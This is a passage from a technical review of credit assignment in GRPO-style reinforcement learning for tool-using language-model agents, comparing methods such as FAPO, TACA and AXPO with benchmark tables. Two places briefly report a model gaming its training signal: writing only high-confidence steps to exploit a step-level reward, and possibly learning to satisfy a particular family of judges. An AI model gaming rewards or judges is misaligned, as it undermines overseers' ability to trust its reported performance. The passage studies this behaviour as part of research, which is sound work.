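Qian and colleagues go too far in concluding that training on these runs reinforces low-quality reasoning. The 74% is an estimate of the value at that point in the run, and the value at the start of a hard problem is probably much lower. If so, the reasoning raised the chance of success and should get a positive advantage, though a smaller one than a reward of 1 gives it.

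Their remedy replaces each run's reward with the average result of eight new endings. If six of the eight are right, the run gets 0.75, whatever its original answer was. GRPO then compares these averages within the group as usual. If a run with a wrong answer still gets a positive advantage, training uses one of its correct new endings instead.

Apart from this replacement and a limit on the length of the new endings, the method leaves the expected reward for the first 90% of the reasoning unchanged and reduces its noise. When the chance of success at the cut is 0.74, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.44 to 0.16. The method is therefore one of the remedies that estimate an action's effect on success more accurately. It does not discourage an early tool error that the agent has fully repaired, because at the 90% point such a run is as likely to succeed as one without the error.

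With this reward, Nemotron-3-Nano, NVIDIA's own model, scored 93.8% on AIME 2025 and 95.4% on AIME 2026, compared with 89.2% and 91.5% under GRPO. The Qwen model gained 2.3 points and 1 point on the same exams. The two methods scored about the same on AIME 2024, and the new reward mostly gave better results on programming problems. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the 3.9-point gain on AIME 2026 is about one problem. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint for each method by its scores on these same tests.

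The extra endings roughly doubled the compute needed to generate runs, but more sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. Giving GRPO eight times as many runs per problem didn't improve its maths results, apart from a 0.4-point gain on one exam. The position of the cut mattered more. Keeping a quarter of the reasoning or less made the model worse than before training, because the average then mostly measures how hard the problem is.

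The length penalties described earlier carry another risk. If training gives extra reward to short correct runs, it favours the successes that are most likely to be lucky.

### Early help and later harm

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when training stops rewarding flawed successes. Their ordinary training gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The modified version also gave −1 for a flawed success. With this change, scores on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended well above those from ordinary training.

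They conclude that flawed successes help early in training and do harm later. GRPO's arithmetic suggests why. When a model can't yet solve a problem soundly, a flawed success may be the only success in its group. Rewarding it reinforces the bad step but also whatever was useful in the attempt, whereas if it counted as a failure, every attempt in the group would have failed and the model would learn nothing from them. Once the model can produce sound solutions, reinforcing flawed ones leaves less probability for the sound ones.

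The final method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), gives a sound solution 1, a flawed success 0 and a wrong answer −1. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the same reward of 0 can encourage flawed successes in one group and discourage them in another:

| Group of eight | Advantage of a sound solution | Advantage of a flawed success | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
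| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Plain GRPO would give every success +1.29 in the first group and +0.38 in the second. FAPO starts to discourage flawed successes on a problem once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, so no one has to choose the timing in advance.

Qwen3-32B was too slow to judge every run, so the researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find the errors, using labels from the larger one. With this smaller judge, training took less than 20% longer than usual. They compared FAPO with ordinary training on Qwen2.5-32B:

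| Test | Score, ordinary → FAPO (%) | Flawed share of correct answers, ordinary → FAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 → 42.4 | 15.5 → 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 → 33.5 | 10.9 → 1.7 |
| GPQA | 51.0 → 53.1 | 45.7 → 42.0 |

Qwen3-32B judged which correct answers were flawed, and it had also labelled the smaller judge's training data, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy this family of judges. A human check also found fewer flawed answers under FAPO, but it covered only 20 correct answers per model and test. It found 4 flawed answers on AIME 2024 under ordinary training and 2 under FAPO, 1 and 0 on AIME 2025, and 10 and 7 on GPQA, where the multiple-choice format leaves more room for guessing.

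Because only the reward differed, these results support the claims that the outcome reward sustains flawed reasoning and that the flaws lower performance. The evidence that flawed successes help early in training is weaker, since it rests mainly on the slower start of the trial version. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, stronger penalties also worked better. Under the paper's formula, the three penalty settings gave a flawed success a reward of 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and the model scored 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 respectively, compared with 32.1 without a penalty. The harshest setting starts to discourage flawed successes once there is even one sound solution for every two wrong answers, so they may help only briefly.

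A finer-grained reward did worse. When the researchers scored solutions by the proportion of steps before the first error, the model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest, and its progress then stalled.

### Evidence on cause and cost in tool use

FAPO's experiments concern written reasoning, and tool errors that the agent repairs may behave differently. The best evidence on why these errors persist again comes from Shang and colleagues. They tried a variant of GRPO that favours the successes with the fewest failed calls when it selects runs for training. The share of failed calls levelled off under plain GRPO but kept falling under this variant. The models had therefore not reached the limit of their coding skill, which suggests that crediting all successes equally had preserved some of the errors.

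The variant also gave shorter responses and higher accuracy on AIME. This is weaker evidence that the errors had lowered performance, because the variant also filtered out badly formatted runs and chose its 16 runs from 32, while plain GRPO sampled only 16.

Zhu and colleagues also found evidence that the reward matters. In FrozenLake, where a program can compute the exact value of every move, rewarding each move by its value made the agent much more reliable when it had few turns. On a tool-calling benchmark without exact values, two methods that give different steps different credit did about as well as GRPO.

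Sometimes a better estimate of the chance of success is enough to discourage errors. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Using its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of the correctness of the final answer, cut the share of flawed solutions from 12.4% to 5.5%. In school maths a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so the reward model learned to recognise wrong steps. A reward model trained this way would not learn to recognise tool errors that an agent nearly always repairs, because those errors rarely change the outcome.

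Lu and colleagues tested directly whether successful responses that contain mistakes do harm, by mixing them into a set of 50,000 training responses. Raising their share from zero to 30% lowered the trained model's scores on two visual maths tests, from 63.1% to 61.3% on one and from 78.6% to 77.0% on the other. Scores on three perception tests barely changed. The model was trained to imitate the responses, so the effect may differ under reinforcement learning.

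Failures that the agent didn't cause can also slow its learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment in which tools randomly returned errors while a 3-billion-parameter agent trained. Lower failure rates did little damage, but a rate of 10% slowed learning and lowered test scores. The experiment did not test the effect of rewarding failures that the agent could have avoided.

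Wang, An and colleagues come closest to measuring how much avoidable tool errors hurt performance across tasks. In all six of their settings, accuracy was 3.3 to 10 points higher when they also rewarded runs for the share of tool calls that worked than when they rewarded only the outcome. Errors also took up a smaller share of the text in all six, and accuracy rose most where that share fell most. But the extra reward also lets the model learn from groups in which every run succeeds or every run fails, so some of the gain may have come from that instead of from fewer errors.

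## How good actions are punished when the task fails

The shared advantage also penalizes good actions in runs that fail. In the group of eight attempts at the `gcd` problem, two of the three failed runs opened with a correct program. Each of those programs received an advantage of −1.29, the same as the later mistake that made the run fail.

Over many runs, these punishments even out, just as the credit for mistakes does. In the worked example, a correct first call still receives its true advantage of +0.048 on average.

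Repairs receive less credit because they only occur in runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose a repaired call leads to success 50% of the time instead of 60%. The chance of success is then 0.52 at the start and 0.4 after the error. The repair raises it to 0.5, but GRPO compares this with the chance at the start, so the repair's average credit is 0.5 − 0.52 = −0.02.

Even so, training on average shifts probability from giving up to repairing, because an agent that gives up after the error always fails and gets −0.52. But that shift requires samples of both choices in similar situations, and a given error may appear only once or twice in a group of eight. If the agent repaired it each time and failed anyway, the update makes those repairs less likely and shifts probability to outputs the agent hasn't tried.

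Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* that penalising a failed call does not teach the agent what to do instead. Their method adds the failed call and an error message to the context, then samples several recoveries. It compares each recovery's reward with those of the others from the same situation, so the baseline in the example would be 0.4 instead of 0.52. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-8B scored 46.75% with this method and 42.75% with GRPO.

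### The total credit on tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a variant of GRPO that counts each run's reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation, so a six-turn run counts six times. The paper adds up the advantages of all the tool-call tokens in a group.

Suppose two runs each succeed in 2 turns, averaging 40 tool-call tokens per turn, and a third fails after 6 turns, averaging 60.

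1. The successful runs supply 4 of the 10 turns, so the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49.
2. Each token in a successful run gets about +1.22, and each token in the failed run gets about −0.82.
3. The successful runs contain 160 tool tokens and the failed run contains 360.
4. The successes contribute about +196 and the failure about −294, for a total of −98.

The objective then divides by the number of tokens the model wrote, which doesn't affect the sign. The total is negative although two of the three runs succeeded. In general,

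$$\sum_i m_i A_i = M\sigma\,(\bar{m}^{+} - \bar{m}^{-})$$

where $m_i$ is the number of tool tokens in run $i$, $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\bar{m}^{+}$ and $\bar{m}^{-}$ are the average tool tokens per turn in successful and failed runs. The total is negative exactly when failed runs contain more tool tokens per turn. The success rate affects its size but not its sign.

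Ordinary GRPO counts each run once. If its loss averages over all tokens, the sign of the total depends on the number of tool tokens per run. Here each success has 80 tool tokens and an advantage of +0.71, while the failure has 360 and an advantage of −1.41, so the total falls to −396. If the failed run had used only 20 tool tokens per turn, the total would be +98 with turn-level counting but −57 with ordinary GRPO. Turn-level counting therefore softens the penalty when failed runs are long.

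### Mistakes and working calls in the same total

The formula holds for any set of tokens, so it can be applied separately to crashed calls and working calls. Within a group, an action gets positive total credit if it is more common in successful runs than in failed ones, so the same rule accounts for both punished good calls and rewarded mistakes.

In a group with four successes and four failures, ordinary GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. In this example, all calls have the same length, so the table counts calls instead of tokens. The numbers are invented.

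| Why the failed runs failed | Crashed calls per run (success, failure) | Working calls per run (success, failure) | Credit on crashed calls | Credit on working calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed and hardly used the tool | 0.5, 0.25 | 1.5, 0.5 | +1 | +4 |
| The agent kept retrying a broken call | 0.5, 3 | 1.5, 0.5 | −10 | +4 |
| The agent misread correct results | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 2.5 | 0 | −4 |

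A negative combined total is not enough to show that training is punishing good tool use. When failures come from endless retries, the total is −6, but the penalty falls on the crashed calls, which deserve it. When they come from misread results, the total is −4, and all of it falls on calls that worked. When they come from guessing, training rewards both the crashed calls and the working ones.

### Long failures and retries

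Many agent-training systems average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long runs more weight. In a sample of 500 training batches, the total tool credit was negative in 80.8% of batches with token averaging, but in only 8.2% when it was recalculated with equal weight for every run. Token averaging turned a positive total negative in 73.6% of batches and a negative total positive in 1%.

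These figures show how much long failures matter, but equal weighting is itself a biased standard. Like the original GRPO formula, it penalizes long loops of failed retries lightly, while token averaging is closer to the plain policy gradient.

Failed runs grow long largely because agents retry. In test runs at the end of training, the agent called the tool again on its next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls and 11.9% of successful ones. The median run went on for another 2,048 tokens after a failed first call and 107 after a successful one. Retries were also more common in failed runs than in successful ones for all four models tested on maths, and for one of them on coding and WebShop. Each retry in a failed run adds tool tokens with a negative advantage, even if the retry works.

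### A decline in tool skill

The 500 batches came from one training run, in which Qwen2.5-3B learned to solve competition maths problems with Python. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 38.95% at step 200 and fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. The agent's use of the tool changed as follows:

| Average over the period | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
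|---|---|---|
| Runs that used the tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per successful run | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per failed run | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool tokens per turn, successful minus failed runs | −24 | −122 |

The agent got worse at using its tool, though it didn't use it less often. This may be because a negative advantage on a working program moves probability to other programs the model could have written, many of which are broken.

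The evidence that negative credit caused the decline is incomplete. Failed runs already had more tool tokens per turn than successful ones in 173 of the first 200 batches, while accuracy was still rising. The gap later became about five times as large, but the decline could also have caused that increase, because more crashes lead to more retries and longer failures.

The averages after step 200 imply that roughly 40% to 60% of the calls in failed runs had crashed, so some of the penalty was deserved. The other calls had worked but got the same negative advantage.

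### TACA's three corrections

The researchers' remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), adds three things to GRPO:

- *Advantage Projection* checks whether the tool tokens in a group have a negative average advantage. If so, it adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average up to zero. In the three-run example it adds about 0.19, so tool tokens get +1.41 in the successful runs and −0.63 in the failed one.
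- *Decision Contrast* compares the average reward of runs that used a tool with that of runs on the same task that answered directly. It adds the difference to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. The correction shrinks when either kind of run is rare.
- *Supervised Replay* stores tool calls from runs with correct answers and trains the model to imitate them in later updates.

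Decision Contrast gives a better estimate of what one choice contributes, whereas Advantage Projection partly changes what training rewards. Inside a tool call, Advantage Projection treats every possible next token alike, so it acts much like a baseline. At the start of a call, it favours using the tool over answering directly, whatever the result. Supervised Replay chooses calls by the final answer, so it can also teach the model to imitate a crashed call from a noisy but successful run.

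With TACA, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 43.51% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 39.90% under the same GRPO variant without the corrections. Accuracy also rose for the three other models tested, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters. On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Variation between training seeds was left to future work, so it is unclear how much these gains would change if the training were repeated.

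They also removed one component at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO without corrections | 28.63 |
| TACA without Advantage Projection | 30.27 |
| TACA without Decision Contrast | 30.58 |
| TACA without Supervised Replay | 30.21 |
| Full TACA | 33.24 |

Removing any one of the three components lowers the score, and the three drops add up to more than the total gain, so the components seem to reinforce each other. Because every version kept at least two of them, the experiment doesn't show how much correcting the negative tool credit would achieve alone. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by run length or standard deviation, scored 29.04%, barely better than the uncorrected version.

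Training can also make an agent abandon its tools. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model used Python in 1.5% of its runs over the first 100 steps when trained with ReTool, an earlier method for training tool use, and in 75.8% when trained with TACA. Accuracy on the training problems was nearly the same, at 49.2% and 48.1%, so answering directly did not lower the ReTool model's accuracy there. The ReTool model averaged 28.59% on the six benchmarks.

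### Correct searches in failed runs

Good actions in failed runs are easier to see with search agents, because the first query is often sound even when the final answer is wrong. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer factual questions with a search engine. They counted the first query of a failed run as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful run. By step 140, about 60% of failed runs began with a correct query.

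In two runs, the agent had to name the winner of the 2015 grand final in Australia's National Rugby League. Both runs began with nearly the same query and led to the same match report. The agent succeeded in one run by answering "North Queensland Cowboys" but failed in the other by answering "North Queensland", so the query in the failed run got a negative advantage too.

Penalizing a failed run can also make a nearly identical successful run less likely. A language model computes each token's probability from an internal representation of the text so far. The two runs have similar representations, so an update that makes a query less likely in the failed run tends to make it less likely in the successful one too. The effect is stronger if the model assigned the failed run a low probability, because improbable tokens produce larger gradients.

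This can lead to *lazy likelihood displacement*, in which training lowers the probability of correct responses or barely raises it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) introduced the term for models that answer in a single turn. Deng and colleagues tested for it in search agents by applying a single GRPO update to one question's group of runs and comparing the probability of the correct runs before and after. They repeated this for other questions. By steps 120 to 140 of training, the update made the correct runs less likely for more than half of the questions.

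A correct run can become less likely without harm, because the model may be spreading its probability over other good ways to phrase a query. Between steps 60 and 120, correct runs became less likely while the average reward still rose. After that, their likelihood fell faster, the gradients grew sharply, and training collapsed. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for all four Qwen models tested, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters. PPO, whose critic can give an early query a different advantage from the final answer, is more stable in similar training. That fits the explanation, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

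Deng and colleagues add a penalty when an update makes a whole turn less likely in a run whose advantage is zero or positive. The penalty applies only to the tokens whose probability fell, and the advantages and the reward stay unchanged. A weak version delayed the collapse by about 20 steps, and a stronger one prevented it. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 48.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for GRPO. The GRPO score comes from the best checkpoint before collapse in an earlier study, so part of the gain may come from training for longer.

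A Llama model with 3 billion parameters stopped searching altogether under ordinary GRPO and averaged 21.2%, but with the penalty it learned to search and reached 37.4%. However, the penalty protects every turn of a successful run, including any faulty or redundant searches.

### Tool calls that rarely lead to success

An agent that uses its tools badly may get little positive credit for using them, even with perfect credit assignment. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. The models could use Python, web search and a zoom tool, or answer without them. Under GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter model used tools in only 20% to 35% of its runs, and this share stayed roughly flat during training.

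On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every run that used one was wrong. For runs without tools, the figure was about 25%. When every run that used a tool fails on a question, the tool calls get a negative advantage if the runs without tools succeed, and zero advantage if those runs fail too.

Part of the difference between 40% and 25% comes from the number of runs. If each run had a 50% chance of success, two tool-using runs would both be wrong a quarter of the time, while six runs without tools would all be wrong only one time in 64.

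A negative advantage for a tool call may also be accurate. If the model currently does better without the tool, even a perfect critic would give the call a negative advantage. But training then produces few examples of better calls.

When all the tool-using runs on a question fail, Agent Explorative Policy Optimization (AXPO) keeps one run's reasoning up to the start of the tool call and samples several new calls and endings from there. It gives priority to runs in which the model was least confident about the call.

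GRPO compares the new endings with one another, and the kept reasoning gets a reward of 1 if any of those endings succeeds. Suppose two of eight original runs succeeded, both without tools. The reasoning that led to a failed tool call then has an advantage of −0.58. If one new ending succeeds, that reasoning counts as a third success in the group, and its advantage rises to +1.29.

If one of four new endings succeeded, the estimated chance of success would be 0.25, not 1. AXPO therefore rewards reasoning for what it can lead to rather than for its average result. This changes the objective as well as the estimate.

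On nine benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% with AXPO and 60.5% with GRPO. Kang and colleagues compared other changes on four of these benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.9 |
| GRPO with a bonus for tool calls | 50.8 |
| GRPO with twice as many runs | 52.4 |
| AXPO, but sampling whole new runs | 52.1 |
| AXPO | 53.9 |

The differences are small, but they suggest that rewarding the model for calling tools doesn't help and that the starting point of the extra samples matters. During AXPO training, the share of runs with a tool call rose by 28 percentage points.

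### A collapse caused by formatting tokens

Tool use can also break down because training makes some tokens too likely. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small Qwen models on BFCL. Under GRPO, the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.5% to 0, and that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 12.5% to 1.5%.

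The failures involved control tokens, the markers that open a tool call or end a turn. In the smaller model, these markers first appeared in the middle of ordinary text. Eventually most outputs consisted of a marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by one that ends the turn.

The collapsed model still had its underlying skill. On a different benchmark, it scored 0 when it wrote calls in the format used in training, while the untrained model scored 31.6%. In another format, the collapsed model scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26%.

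Hao and colleagues don't trace which runs or rewards made the markers so likely, so their study doesn't show whether credit assignment played a role. But when the marker that opens a tool call is already too likely, a correction like Advantage Projection would not restore the missing call by giving the marker more credit.

Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training worked better. When every attempt at a task failed, the researchers trained the model to imitate the correct solution. The final scores were 20% for the smaller model and 23.25% for the larger one. Adding written critiques of the model's attempts raised the smaller model's score to 25.75% but lowered the larger one's to 19.5%.

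The supervised training also made the smaller model dependent on the training format. On the other benchmark, in the unfamiliar format, it scored 8.75% without the critiques and 12% with them, both less than half its score before any training.

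## Why the problem may be worse for small models

Xu and colleagues argue that models with 4 to 7 billion parameters are especially likely to have their mistakes rewarded. They say such models often write code that fails, retry it in long loops and fill their context with error messages. They saw accuracy on AIME 2025 fall during training when failed calls spiked, but they did not compare the effect across model sizes.

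The full argument has seven links, and the evidence for them varies:

| Proposed effect of small size | Status |
|---|---|
| More failed tool calls | Measured |
| More noisy successes | Calculated, and dependent on how often the model repairs its errors |
| Longer retry loops | Measured in models below 2 billion parameters, with no clear trend above that |
| More harm from errors in the context | Harm measured, but large models suffer it too |
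| Fewer mixed groups | Calculated, and true only on tasks the model rarely solves |
| Weaker assessment of its own steps | Conjectured |
| Less money for extra sampling or a critic | Conjectured |

### Failed calls and noisy successes

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) compared the tool calls of untrained Qwen3 models with reference calls. On its largest dataset, the share of exact matches rose from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 76.6% at 4 billion, but only to 78.3% at 32 billion. The gap between model sizes can be much wider in longer tasks. In the ALFWorld measurements by Wang, An and colleagues, the untrained 4B model's runs were about three times as likely to contain a failed action as the 8B model's.

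A modest error rate per call can affect many runs. Suppose a task needs five tool calls, each call fails independently with the same probability, and the agent repairs every failure. At a 5% error rate, 23% of successful runs contain at least one failed call ($1 - 0.95^5$). At a 30% error rate, 83% do ($1 - 0.7^5$).

Real agents repair far fewer errors at the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues gave a model 191 BFCL runs that they had cut off after a failed call. Its next action corrected the call 27.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 41.4% afterwards. If the agent gets one chance to repair each error and otherwise fails the task, the share of successful runs that contain an error falls:

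| Repair rate | Noisy successes at a 5% error rate | Noisy successes at a 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 83% |
| 41.4% | 10% | 56% |
| 27.2% | 7% | 42% |

When a model doesn't repair an error, the run fails, so it isn't counted among the successful runs that contain errors. A small model that is bad at repairing its errors therefore has fewer of these noisy successes than its error rate suggests.

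It also gets a clearer signal against those mistakes. In the earlier example with one critical call, a correct or repaired call leads to success 60% of the time. If the agent errs 30% of the time and repairs 27.2% of its errors, an error has an advantage of −0.31, and one or two samples reduce the standard error to about 0.31.

At a repair rate of 95%, the same agent needs about 560 samples of the error, which take about 1,900 runs to collect. An agent that makes the error in only 5% of runs needs about 300 samples at that repair rate, but collecting them takes about 6,000 runs. An outcome reward is therefore slowest to discourage mistakes that are rare and easy to repair. These are likely to make up a larger share of a strong model's mistakes.

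### Retries and error messages

Very small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six models were to write a particular faulty call, first with no failed attempt in the context and then with the call and its error message included. Gumaan made the faulty calls by altering correct ones, so every model faced the same mistakes. The first two columns of figures give the probability of the faulty call among four candidates, and the last shows how often the model's most probable output repeated it exactly.

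| Model | Before the failure | After the failure | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 48% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1% | 25% | 0% |

Within the SmolLM2 family, larger models repeat themselves less, but the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model repeats itself less than the largest SmolLM2 model. A straight line fitted to all six models puts the end of the effect at about 38 billion parameters, but this estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan therefore rejects the estimate as a forecast.

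Most of the effect comes from copying. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had run left 83% of the increase in the models' likelihood of repeating the call. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase and nearly all exact repeats. Developers can therefore shorten some retry loops without changing the reward, by recording failures differently.

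In somewhat larger models, retries don't fall steadily with size. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports these retry rates on maths problems:

| Model | Retry rate in successful runs | Retry rate in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9% | 88.7% |

The 7B model could write only half as many tokens per turn as the others, which may have affected its retry rate. A low retry rate isn't always good either, since an agent has to try again to repair an error. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trained agents to work with code repositories, does fit the proposed pattern. Its 7B agent had a lower tool success rate than the 14B and 32B agents, and its runs grew much longer during training. But the reward included tool success, so the result does not show what an outcome reward alone would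 do.

Once errors are in the context, larger models are vulnerable too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals.

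The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This held for models from 4 billion to more than 200 billion parameters, although the larger ones were more accurate when the history was correct. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

These histories contained wrong answers without error messages, so the result may not fully apply to failed tool calls. The result suggests that small models are at a disadvantage mainly because they put more errors into their context, rather than because each error harms them more. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, also found that for most models, runs with more tool errors succeeded less often. The link was strongest for GPT-5. However, hard tasks may cause both the errors and the failures.

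### Groups with no contrast

A model that rarely succeeds gives GRPO few mixed groups to learn from. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of eight is mixed with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The chance that a group of eight runs is mixed, meaning it contains both successes and failures, is 34% at a success rate of 5% and 99% at 50%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would need about 90 runs per task to reach 99%. About five in six of its mixed groups of eight contain only one success. Because GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, a run that succeeded by luck or despite many errors can dominate what the model learns from the task.

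The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 95% of the time gets mixed groups only 34% of the time, the same as one that succeeds 5% of the time. A smaller model's groups therefore show less contrast on hard tasks but can show more on easy ones. For example, GRPO-trained models in *TRIAGE* (2026) solved 45.2% of ALFWorld tasks at 1.7 billion parameters and 79.6% at 7 billion. If all the tasks were equally hard, 99% of the smaller model's groups of eight would be mixed, compared with 84% of the larger model's. Developers can also choose easier tasks for a small model.

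In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions by reading evidence over several turns. Under GRPO, the model improved at first, but eventually all its outputs broke the required format. Every run then received the same penalty of −2, so the model had no signal to help it recover, and learning stopped. Adding rewards for individual reading turns kept the scores from becoming identical and prevented this failure. Dou tested only one model, so the experiment does not show whether a larger one would have avoided the problem.

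### Self-assessment and budgets

Small models may also be worse at recognising which of their own steps were mistakes. This would matter for remedies in which the agent grades or corrects its own runs. The closest evidence comes from separate judge models with at least 8 billion parameters. *TRIAGE* tested whether Qwen3 models could find harmful or redundant steps in successful runs. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are bad with the share of bad steps that the judge flags.

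| Judge | F1 without reasoning first | F1 with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 88.6 |

Letting the judge reason first mattered far more than its size, though the test set contained only 35 such steps. A smaller model can also learn the task, since Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to find errors in written solutions. This work does not test whether an untrained 1.5B or 3B agent can judge its own tool calls.

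The budget argument is more about developers than models. Xu and colleagues note that generating runs usually takes over 80% of training time, so sampling twice as many runs increases training time by over 80%. Live tools add costs that don't fall when the model is smaller. In *CacheRL*, Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B agent on stored tool results instead, which they say cut the cost of a run from dollars to fractions of a cent.

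However, a small model needs less compute per token, and so does a critic of the same size. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore collect more runs from a small model than from a large one, unless tool fees make up most of the spending. The disadvantage arises when developers choose a small model because they have little compute.

### Gains at different sizes

Before training, small models can be so bad with tools that access to them lowers accuracy. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, prompting Qwen2.5-1.5B to use Python cut its average maths accuracy from 20.96% to 5.51%, a loss of about three quarters. The 3B model fell from 31.56% to 20.17%, a loss of about a third. These results support the first step in the argument, but they were measured before any reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence about credit assignment.

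A better test is whether fixes for credit assignment failures help small models more. The next table covers TACA, which adjusts the credit on tool calls and replays calls from successful runs, and TRIAGE, which adds rewards for steps that a judge labels as useful. Both build on a version of GRPO. The last column shows each gain divided by the share of attempts that failed under the baseline.

| Remedy and task | Model | Baseline → remedy (%) | Gain (points) | Failures removed |
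|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA, maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.63 → 33.24 | 4.61 | 6.5% |
| TACA, maths | Qwen2.5-3B | 39.90 → 43.51 | 3.61 | 6.0% |
| TACA, maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.59 → 45.97 | 3.38 | 5.9% |
| TACA, maths | Llama-3.2-1B | 13.61 → 15.17 | 1.56 | 1.8% |
| TRIAGE, WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 37.5 → 55.9 | 18.4 | 29% |
| TRIAGE, WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 77.2 | 7.1 | 24% |
| TRIAGE, ALFWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.2 → 56.4 | 11.2 | 20% |
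| TRIAGE, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6 → 87.5 | 7.9 | 39% |
| TRIAGE, Search-QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.4 → 42.3 | 2.9 | 5% |
| TRIAGE, Search-QA | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3 → 48.1 | 4.8 | 8% |

The smaller Qwen model gains more points everywhere except on Search-QA, but it also has more room to improve. As a share of remaining failures, TACA's gains on the three Qwen models are nearly equal, and the ranking on ALFWorld reverses. Neither scale is the correct one, so a pattern that appears on only one of them is weak evidence. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the TACA experiments, has the smallest gain on both scales.

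The TACA comparison also uses only one training run per model and method. The TRIAGE results for ALFWorld and WebShop average ten runs each, with standard deviations of around 2 points. If TACA's results varied that much between runs, the difference between two gains would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than the 1.23-point difference between the gains at 1.5B and 7B.

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method for training search agents that directs extra sampling towards promising points in a search. It beat GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same situation, by 2.9 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 1.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. The paper suggests that smaller models waste more of their sampling on unpromising searches. The gain is also larger for the smaller model as a share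 of GiGPO's failures (4.6% against 3.1%), but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

Small models also gain more from some changes unrelated to credit assignment. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) improved the prompts of Qwen2.5 agents without reinforcement learning, which raised performance by 11.2% at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4% at 32 billion. Choosing in advance whether to split a task between several agents helped the larger model more, with gains of 3.6% at 1.5 billion and 7.9% at 32 billion. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models on tasks they generate for themselves, reports larger absolute gains for smaller models.

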